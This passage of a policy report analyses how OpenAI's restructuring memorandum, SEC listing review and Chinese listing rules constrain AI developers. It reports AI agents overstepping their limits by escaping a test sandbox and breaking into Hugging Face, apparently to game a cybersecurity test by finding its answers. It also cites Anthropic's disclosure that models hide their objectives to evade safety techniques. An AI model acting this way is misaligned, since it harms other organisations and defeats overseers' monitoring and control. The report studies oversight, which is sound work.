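Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, thought the attorneys general should have blocked the deal, which he called "hastily arranged" in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). OpenAI gave formal notice only two weeks before Bonta's office signed, but the investigation had already lasted well over a year. OpenAI then used the approval in court, arguing that Musk was trying to "usurp" the two states' authority (Swift, *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states' authority over for-profit transition*, 2025). A jury rejected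 Musk's suit in May 2026 because he had waited too long to bring it (The Sacramento Bee, 2026), so the case did not establish how much an attorney general's approval protects a company against other challengers.

### What OpenAI promised

The main text is the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. It has 28 clauses, some of them standard contract terms. Delaware's statement contains nearly the same commitments, except for those about keeping OpenAI's headquarters in California.

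The most important promise, in clause 8, is that the PBC's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI had to write this rule into the PBC's certificate of incorporation. Suppose that a new model is ready, a rival is about to release a similar one, and OpenAI's safety staff want six more weeks of testing. The directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the lost revenue against the risk, but OpenAI's directors may not count the revenue. They could still release the model immediately if they believed that delay would harm the mission, perhaps by letting a less careful rival take the lead. If their real reason was money, an outsider would find that very hard to prove.

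The memorandum also doesn't define a safety or security issue. The decision to release a model that can find flaws in software presumably counts as one, but a decision to lobby against a safety law might not. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering such lobbying.

Clauses 9 to 11 protect the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which is part of the nonprofit's board and oversees how the company develops and releases models. The SSC must remain part of the nonprofit, and a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC must give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The SSC can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even if the model is below the risk thresholds that would normally prevent one. This discretion is valuable because thresholds cover only the dangers that someone anticipated.

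These clauses mostly preserve powers that the committee already had. Its approval right must be "consistent with current practice", and its full powers are set out in a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. The attorneys general gained a promise that the restructuring would not remove those powers, but OpenAI can still change the committee's authority later as long as it tells Bonta in advance.

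The SSC's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the PBC's board. This ban covers only the chair, and in October 2025 every other director of the nonprofit was also a director of the PBC. When the deal closed, the chair was the computer scientist Zico Kolter. He can attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees. He also receives the information that the PBC's directors regularly receive, and anything else they get about safety and security.

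That overlap weakens the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint all the PBC's directors, and the company needs its written approval to change the mission or sell itself. But the nonprofit directors who would have to dismiss the company's board are almost the same people as the board. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The memorandum's remedies are modest. OpenAI had one year to appoint a second director who serves only the nonprofit, and directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties.

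Other clauses give Bonta information:

- The PBC must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.
- Members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in its own rights as a shareholder or a move of either headquarters out of California.

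The notice clause is well drafted in that a notice omitting material facts does not count as filed, so OpenAI cannot start the 21 days with a vague letter. But the clause gives Bonta no veto. If he opposed a planned change of control, he would have three weeks to negotiate or prepare a lawsuit under charity law. A safety incident, however serious, does not trigger the clause.

### What the agreement leaves out

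The memorandum contains no technical standard. It refers to "applicable risk thresholds" without specifying them, so OpenAI sets them and can change them. Clause 12 is even looser, because almost any measure would arguably satisfy its commitment that OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others.

Events in 2026 showed why this gap matters. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, contains its rules for deciding when a model is safe to release. In May 2026 the company also published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain (2026) compares the two and calls the newer one "watered-down". The older framework commits OpenAI to work with outside evaluators and to stop developing a model further once it reaches a critical level of capability in cyberattacks, in biology and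 chemistry, or in AI research. The newer framework omits the commitment to stop development and provides only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. It also applies largely to models that OpenAI releases to customers, while the older one covers internal use as well.

SB 53 penalties apply to the newer, weaker document. The memorandum does not mention the older framework by name, though it could have made that framework binding, for example by requiring Bonta's consent before OpenAI relaxed it. As a result, neither SB 53 nor the memorandum directly enforces the strictest promises OpenAI has made about its models.

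The memorandum also does not provide for an outside monitor or give any independent party the right to inspect how OpenAI tests a model. Bonta can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice. Unless his office opens a formal investigation, it depends on what the company says in meetings.

The third gap is that no clause sets a financial penalty for breaking a promise. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where Bonta could ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. For a first breach, the company would mainly risk such an order, legal costs and bad publicity. The agreement is stronger on duration, because it has no end date and neither side can terminate it alone.

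Bonta could also argue that his promise not to object no longer binds him if OpenAI hid material facts during the review, because clause 22 makes the promise depend on their disclosure. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked him to revisit the deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). It wanted him to find out whether OpenAI had withheld details about a contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and another director own shares. OpenAI signed the $20 billion contract about two months after the memorandum. The coalition did not prove that OpenAI had withheld anything, and a court would probably hesitate to undo a restructuring on which investors have relied for a year.

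### The safety committee's record

The best evidence that the SSC affects what OpenAI does comes from Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit. Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody at the company had pushed back.

If those delays gave OpenAI time to find or fix a danger, the committee made the company safer. But Kolter's account is incomplete, and it is not publicly known which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, or whether the staff would have delayed them anyway. The committee also existed before the restructuring, so the deal can be credited with keeping it in the nonprofit but not with creating it.

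The committee may be too small for its job. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. As of September 2026, the nonprofit had hired people to give away money but had no chief executive. The committee can overrule the company on safety, but at the Musk trial Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

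Under clause 13 of the memorandum, the company must provide, free of charge, the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably requires for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The nonprofit's directors can therefore demand staff for the SSC, and if it lacks staff, they are at least partly responsible.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until days later, after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents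 had apparently been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said that the incident had not affected customer data, its products or its service.

Not For Private Gain uses OpenAI's own disclosures to show that there had been warnings. In late June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". In early July, agents crashed an internal server, and the company repaired it and resumed testing three days later. The automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning did not run on these tests.

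Each of these decisions concerned safety and security, so clause 8 required OpenAI's directors to put the mission first in any that reached them. The incident does not prove that they broke this rule, because staff may have misjudged the danger without thinking about profit, and the directors may have known nothing about it. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it told the SSC about the earlier warnings.

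The committee's power to halt a release would not have helped, because the models were still in testing. The committee could have demanded better isolation or monitoring, since its remit includes development, but only if it knew about the problem. Under the memorandum, Kolter's right to information depends on what the company's board receives, and staff are not required to tell Kolter or the board when a safeguard fails.

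OpenAI said afterwards that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would oversee its investigation. The company published a technical report, tightened internet access during tests, added monitoring and slowed some of its training. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, after developers accidentally left them in environments that were not isolated. Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's case as the most serious in scope, sophistication and impact.

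### Which promises OpenAI kept in the first year

Two published assessments examine OpenAI's compliance, and both come from campaigners. The signatories of Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report include Tyler Whitmer, who is also a lawyer in a private suit against OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published about a year after the deal, came from campaigners who had written to Bonta in May 2026 to criticise the overlapping boards. Both assessments rely on public evidence. The attorneys general should know more, since OpenAI has to give Bonta's office documents such as the contract on the SSC's approval right.

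| Clause and promise | Status after one year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3: Mission stays the same | Disputed | Not For Private Gain found no change since the deal. The *OpenAI Report Card* objects that OpenAI dropped references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. |
| 8: Directors consider only the mission on safety | Disputed | The rule is in the company's charter. Critics cite the Hugging Face incident as a sign that the company does not follow it. OpenAI says it takes misaligned behaviour seriously. |
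| 9: Contract gives the SSC an approval right | Unknown | OpenAI has not published the contract. |
| 10: SSC chair stays off the company's board | Met | Kolter serves only on the nonprofit's board. |
| 11: SSC can delay or halt releases | Met | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay. |
| 12: OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers and others | Disputed | OpenAI has added protections for minors. Florida's attorney general, among others, has sued over their adequacy. |
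| 13: Company gives the nonprofit the resources it needs | Disputed | Critics see no staff for safety oversight. The agreement on resources is not public. |
| 14: Second director serves only the nonprofit | Met | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. |
| 15: Most company directors are independent | Disputed | Altman is the only executive on the board, but several other directors have business ties to OpenAI. |
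| 17: Annual public report | Unknown, possibly late | None had appeared by September 2026. The first was due around the end of October. |
| 18: Regular meetings with the attorney general | Unknown | Neither side has disclosed when they met or what they discussed. |
| 19: 21 days' notice of major changes | Not yet tested | As of September 2026, no public event was known to have required notice. |

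Most of the promises that OpenAI has clearly kept are about who holds which position, which outsiders can easily check. A company could satisfy every condition marked "met" in the table and still run a dangerous test. The promises whose status is uncertain concern conduct, documents and private meetings.

OpenAI appointed Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, before the deadline. This fulfilled the clause but did not settle the argument over how much the two boards should overlap. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the "bare minimum", because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still serve on both boards. Its main criticism is of the memorandum, which required only one more director who does not serve on both. Not For Private Gain finished its assessment before the appointment and treated the seat as empty.

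The report card also overstates clause 13 of the memorandum. It says the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff and resource the SSC properly, but the clause covers whatever the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission and never mentions the committee. A critic could make a good argument that those needs include staff for the SSC, but a judge would have to accept it before OpenAI could be in breach.

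The dispute about directors' independence has a similar cause. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Under the memorandum, directors don't count as independent if they have a relationship that could compromise their judgement, but the company's board decides who has such a relationship.

### California's lawsuit

In September 2026, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and he served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the PBC and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

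In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He says OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but told his office there had been more than 80. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also accuses the company of stonewalling by answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

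OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and said the company would keep working constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI had also asked Governor Newsom to strengthen SB 53 with independent audits and shutdown controls, which would bind its competitors too.

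The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by the community. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions the memorandum. Bonta could still use it in the case, for instance as evidence of what OpenAI had promised, but he could have brought claims under both laws even without the restructuring.

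Bonta had practical reasons to choose the general laws. Under the memorandum, he would have to prove that directors considered profit in a safety decision or that the SSC lacked a power it was supposed to have, whereas his unfair competition claim can rely on the difference between what OpenAI told the public and what it did. The general laws also offer stronger remedies. Bonta is asking for binding orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. Courts can also count violations in other ways, such as by the number of customers misled, which could make the total far larger.

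Clause 23 of the memorandum left Bonta free to do this by providing that the agreement does not affect either side's rights in other litigation. That was sensible drafting, because he would now have a much weaker case if he had given up such claims in exchange for the governance promises.

The suit also suggests that the memorandum's information clauses did not work well. OpenAI was supposed to give Bonta's office timely information about its operations before their regular meetings. If OpenAI had explained each loss of control at those meetings, Bonta would have had less need for subpoenas and less reason to complain about the answers. His office may have failed to ask the right questions, but a duty to report serious incidents would have made asking unnecessary.

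Developers that never made such a deal can face similar claims. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is a private suit by four advocacy organisations against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI. Whitmer is one of the plaintiffs' lawyers. Bonta's review did not give the other developers a committee like the SSC, but the same Unfair Competition Law applies to all of them.

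The nonprofit was supposed to supervise the company, so there is a case for suing it if it failed to do so. But any penalty it pays would come from the charitable assets that Bonta's review was meant to protect. An order requiring it to hire staff for the SSC, or to review tests of dangerous models in advance, would avoid that problem and fit its duties better.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and the publication of findings. The pilot is close to the outside monitoring that the attorneys general did not obtain in 2025. But the memorandum does not require it, so OpenAI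 could end it without breaking its agreement with California.

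## Stock market listings

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has been a commercial company since its founding, so it never needed an attorney general's clearance to take investors' money. But it had to satisfy the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when it first sold shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. The IPO was the largest on record, with a base offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

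The SEC conducts a *disclosure review*, in which it checks that a company offering securities discloses the material facts to investors but does not judge whether the company deserves to list. A developer with a dangerous model may therefore sell its shares as long as it describes the danger accurately. An authority that conducts a *merit review* may refuse a listing because of the company's quality or conduct.

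### How an offering gets through the SEC

The Securities Act of 1933 bars a company from selling shares to the public until a *registration statement* for them has taken effect. Most American companies use Form S-1. Its main part is the prospectus, which is written for investors. Companies usually send the SEC a confidential draft first. Anthropic did so on 1 June 2026 and said this gave it the option to list once the SEC had completed its review.

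SEC staff read the draft and send back written comments, usually within about a month, and the company revises the text until the staff have no more comments. If a developer writes that it tests its models for dangerous capabilities before release, the staff might ask what supports that statement, whether it covers models used only internally, and what the company did when a model failed. If the developer doesn't test its internal models, the staff can make it say so but can't make it start testing them.

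The company has to publish the registration statement at least fifteen days before it begins presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic published on 26 October, 21 weeks after sending the draft. By default a registration statement takes effect twenty days after filing, but companies nearly always include a clause that postpones this until the SEC sets a date. They do this because they want to choose when to sell, and because selling shares over the objections of SEC staff would alarm investors and expose the company to lawsuits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the clause on its cover.

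The default rule limits the SEC's leverage. A company tired of waiting could remove the clause and wait twenty days. To stop the sale, the SEC would then have to open formal proceedings and show that the statement was false or incomplete. It could not simply delay until the company's financing expired, which is roughly what happened to Standard General at the FCC.

The SEC has some discretion over the date, and by statute it must consider the public interest as well as the protection of investors. It has occasionally used this discretion to change what a company does. In 2012 the investment firm Carlyle planned to make its shareholders take disputes to private arbitration instead of court. SEC staff resisted, and Carlyle dropped the plan. In September 2025 the SEC announced that arbitration clauses would no longer affect its decisions on timing. A future SEC could try the same tactic to obtain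 a promise about model testing. However, the Carlyle clause concerned shareholders' right to sue, which is much closer to the SEC's purpose than protecting strangers from a dangerous model.

Once the shares are sold, buyers can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act if the registration statement was materially false or misleading. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake, but its directors and banks can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Suppose a developer hid failed safety tests, an accident exposed them, and the share price fell from $83 to $50. The loss would be $33 a share, or $32.3 billion across 980 million shares. Damages would be lower, because the developer would not have to pay for any part of the fall that had another cause, but they would still far exceed the $1 million that California can demand for a violation of SB 53. However,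 the developer would be paying for hiding the failed tests, so if it had disclosed them and then had the same accident, shareholders would have had little to sue over.

The law also defines materiality by what matters to investors. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its magnitude for the company. A 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost a developer $200 billion has an expected cost of $2 billion, so it clearly belongs in the prospectus. If the accident did $1 trillion of damage to other people but courts made the developer pay only $200 billion, the remaining $800 billion would not enter the calculation.

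Within those limits, the rules encourage companies to be specific. In a 2023 case about Facebook, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. A developer whose models have already escaped a test environment therefore takes a legal risk if it warns investors only that an escape could happen.

### Adding a safety condition to a listing

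American states used to conduct merit reviews. In 1980 Massachusetts barred its residents from buying newly issued Apple shares because officials thought the investment too risky. A 1996 federal law ended such reviews for shares on the main national exchanges. States can still prosecute fraud, but a governor or attorney general who thinks a developer is too dangerous to list cannot keep it off Nasdaq.

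Congress could create that power, and it has attached conditions to listings before. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required exchanges to refuse to list companies without an independent audit committee. A 2020 law bans trading in a company's shares if American officials have been unable to inspect its auditor for several years in a row. A similar law could bar a frontier developer from listing unless an accredited evaluator had tested every model it released in the previous year. The SEC has no experts in model testing, but it could rely on the evaluator's certificate much as it relies on an accountant's audit.

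If such a rule applied only on the day of listing, a developer could cut its testing the following week. A continuing rule would prevent this and would also cover developers that have already listed, such as Meta, SpaceX and Google's parent, Alphabet. However, the usual sanction for breaking a listing rule is removal from the exchange, which would first hurt the company's shareholders, including pension funds. The SEC would be very reluctant to delist a company worth more than a trillion dollars, and a developer would know this. Fines or a ban on issuing new shares would be easier to impose and so more credible as threats.

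An exchange could adopt a safety rule without Congress, but the SEC would have to approve it, and the rule would have to serve the purposes of the securities laws. In *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. SEC* (2024), the Fifth Circuit struck down a Nasdaq rule on board diversity by nine votes to eight because it was too remote from those purposes. The rule only required companies to disclose the diversity of their boards and, if they fell short of a target, to explain why. The argument for a safety rule would be stronger, since an AI disaster could wipe out shareholders' investments, but the rule would also require much more of companies. Exchanges also compete for listings, so if only Nasdaq required outside testing, a developer could list on the New York Stock Exchange instead.

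### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and reports that people inside the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic's models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research or corrupt the training of later models. The company adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure their alignment. It also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accidents.

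*Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes another passage, in which the company admits that it might not notice a sharp acceleration in its own development until afterwards. If capabilities then outpaced safety measures, the company might be unable to assess or reduce the resulting risks.

These admissions are useful to an official deciding what to ask a developer. But Anthropic had already made many of them elsewhere, and including them in a prospectus also protects the company, because investors who were warned of an event will find it hard to sue if it occurs.

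Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but not its risks to everyone else. One would expect this under the *Basic* test. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills among people who depend on it. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" on harms to outsiders. Delaware law already provides some basis for this, since it requires a public benefit corporation like Anthropic to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. But the statute lets the company choose its own measures, and Chakravorti finds that Anthropic has so far reported effort rather than results.

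The prospectus also had to explain who controls the company. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees with no financial stake, to keep the company to its mission. It has divided votes and profits among several classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public | One vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
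| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1 percent of votes on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where law requires |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of the Class T directors |

The cover of the prospectus states that the Class T directors will make up a majority of the board, but the trust directly elects only three of the seven directors. Shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold most of the shareholder votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). If the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees thought unsafe, the trustees could replace three directors but would still be one vote short of a majority.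 Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust also has no say in everyday decisions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is more critical. He reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and he thinks the trust seems sound for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

Anthropic's directors also have a looser duty than OpenAI's, because they may consider lost revenue when deciding whether to delay a release. The 2025 memorandum forbids OpenAI's directors to do so. SEC staff could require Anthropic to explain its rule clearly, but could not ask it to adopt OpenAI's stricter one.

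Anthropic sets out its main safety commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers risk reports and reviews by outsiders. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, between the draft and public filings. The listing did not stop Anthropic from changing the policy. If the company weakens it, securities law may require it to tell investors, but the SEC does not have to approve the change. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to host outside evaluators but not to slow down alone, because the company wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

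Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of a safety decision costing the company money. Anthropic refused the military unrestricted lawful use of its models, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Department of War labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation. Nolan reports that the prospectus warns of lasting harm to the company's reputation, and of customers delaying or avoiding purchases, however the litigation ends. Mowshowitz still thinks the prospectus as a whole plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

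The SEC has not ruled on any of this. The prospectus cover must by law state that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the shares, and claiming otherwise is a crime. SEC staff may have pressed the company on safety testing or the trust in their comments, but the SEC normally publishes its comment letters no sooner than twenty business days after a registration statement takes effect, which for this offering means mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

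### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI has not listed its shares, but it has attracted more official attention than Anthropic. In a letter of 12 May 2026, before OpenAI had filed anything, ten Republican-led states asked the SEC to examine its offering closely. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reports that the states, led by Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" once OpenAI's shares entered common investment funds. They were concerned about Sam Altman's personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, and did not ask for any change in how it tests models.

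However, the attorneys general wanted more than disclosure. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* quotes their demand that the SEC "must not permit that apparent misconduct to persist" after a listing. The SEC's review does not give it the power to stop such conduct. It can make OpenAI disclose a conflict of interest, and investors can then decide whether they mind. In Fortune (2026), a coalition of more than 50 groups asked for full disclosure of the tension between OpenAI's charitable duties and its shareholders' returns, which fits the SEC's role better.

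On 8 June OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft IPO filing. Four days later New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed it on behalf of a coalition of 42 state attorneys general. The coalition wanted documents on advertising, health data, the treatment of children and older people, and internal policies, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (Tom's Hardware) also lists safety policies and sycophancy, some models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and already had protections for minors and people in distress, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (AsiaOne, 2026).

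The filing probably did not trigger the investigation, because 42 offices are unlikely to have agreed on a subpoena in four days, and the complaints about ChatGPT and vulnerable users were older than the filing. The states could also have acted without a planned listing. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, state attorneys general (2026) wrote to the company citing consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, which apply whether or not its shares trade. A planned listing makes such an investigation more awkward for OpenAI, because the company would have to describe it to investors and would be liable for errors in the description.

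There is also no good evidence that the investigation delayed the listing. OpenAI had already said in its 8 June announcement that it might be a while before it went public (quoted in Fortune, 2026). By the end of June it was reportedly considering 2027 because Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). That report came before the Hugging Face attack. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. At the time, OpenAI's losses were widening and Anthropic was overtaking it on revenue (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

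Altman gave safety as a reason for delaying the listing only in September, when he ruled out 2026 and said that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). The decision also has financial reasons, and a chief executive has an obvious interest in giving a responsible one. In November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready to go public in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By December OpenAI had also cut its target for a private fundraising round from $30 billion to $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

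Safety may well have contributed to the postponement of OpenAI's listing. A company that lists soon after a serious accident has to describe it while investigators are still establishing the facts, and an error could cost the company billions under section 11. If that risk influenced OpenAI, disclosure law affected the timing. But postponing a listing makes a model safer only if the company uses the time for safety work, and no public authority required OpenAI to do that.

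### China's controls on overseas listings

China gives its officials far more discretion over listings, partly because of the ride-hailing company Didi, which raised $4.4 billion on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 June 2021. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced a cybersecurity review and stopped the company from registering new users. It then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and the following month the regulator fined it about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking data laws.

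In the United States, an authority's leverage usually falls once a deal closes. Didi lost more after its listing than most companies lose before one, because the Chinese regulator could cut off its business at any time. The case still harmed everyone involved, including foreign shareholders who had bought in days before the regulator acted, and China responded by moving its review to before the listing. Since February 2022, an online platform with personal data on more than a million users has had to apply for a cybersecurity review before it lists abroad. Since March 2023, Chinese companies have also had to file their overseas listing plans with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC). A company cannot list abroad if the authorities find that doing so may endanger national security.

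These rules include a merit review, meaning that an official can refuse a company even if it has disclosed everything. China has applied the same approach at home, for example by making polluting companies pass environmental checks before listing.

Two developers of large models, Zhipu and MiniMax, went through the newer system and began trading in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026, each raising more than $500 million. Both had to complete the CSRC filing, which covers Hong Kong. The compulsory cybersecurity review covers listings "abroad", which lawyers generally read as excluding Hong Kong, although the internet regulator can call in for review any case it thinks affects national security. Neither company faced anything like Didi's treatment. Hong Kong's exchange has its own merit test, which requires a company and its business to be "suitable for listing" in the exchange's opinion.

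Chinese officials could fit a safety condition into this system more easily than the SEC could. A model that helps people make weapons plainly affects national security, and a company is unlikely to defeat the security authorities in court. But none of the published conditions for either listing concerned testing for dangerous capabilities. The rules grew out of worries about data reaching foreign governments, and officials have mostly used them to address those worries. Much of the process is private, so outsiders would also struggle to check whether a company had kept any safety promise.

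### Whether public markets make developers more careful

Some people expect pressure from the stock market to achieve what the SEC cannot. Gadinis thinks the incentive to be transparent could matter as much as Anthropic's trust, because investors will keep asking questions and the company will want their confidence. Listed companies must publish results every quarter and report a material cybersecurity incident on their own systems within four business days of judging it material. A break-in at another company, like the one at Hugging Face, might not have to be reported under this rule. Still, a listed developer that disclosed only some of its losses of control, as California accuses OpenAI of doing, would run a serious legal risk.

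Listing also makes it much easier to sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose. Delaware law normally requires shareholders bringing such a claim to own 2 percent of the company's shares. That would be $35 billion of Anthropic's shares at its value after its first day of trading, about $1.75 trillion. Once a company lists, $2 million of shares is enough, so a small foundation could qualify. The foundation would probably lose, because courts defer to directors who are informed and have no personal interest in the decision, but its lawyers might obtain internal documents about how the board weighed safety.

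The opposite worry is that investors will punish a company for delaying a release. If a developer holds back a model for three months, its next quarterly report will show the lost revenue but not the accident the delay may have prevented. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly, and asked whether competition from less restrictive Chinese models might lead American developers to loosen their safeguards.

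Research on workplace accidents gives this worry some support. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found higher injury rates at firms that met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at firms that missed or comfortably beat them. This is consistent with managers cutting safety spending or pushing staff harder to reach a target. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) found that injury rates fell after private equity firms took listed companies private. But injuries are frequent and easy to count, and managers may treat the risk of a rare catastrophe differently.

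Private companies face this pressure too. In February 2026, nine months before it listed, Anthropic abandoned a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Mowshowitz estimates that the company has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power and has $131 billion on hand. Most of the difference has to come from sales or new investors, and a long delay to a profitable model would threaten both, whether or not the shares are publicly traded.

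Anthropic's share structure weakens both effects. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote, so they can ignore fund managers who want faster releases as well as those who want more testing. Shareholders who dislike the founders' decisions can sell, which lowers the share price and makes shares less useful for paying staff and raising money. The listing's effect on the company's conduct therefore depends heavily on how willing the seven founders are to accept a lower share price for the sake of safety.

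## Merger review

If another company bought Anthropic, the founders would lose their voting control, and competition authorities in several countries would probably have to clear the purchase. These authorities can object to a merger only if it harms competition. Regulators of particular industries often apply a broader test, which is whether a deal serves the public interest. In 2025 the FCC used its version of that test to change the diversity policies of four companies and the way a television network handles complaints about its news.

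### How competition authorities review a merger

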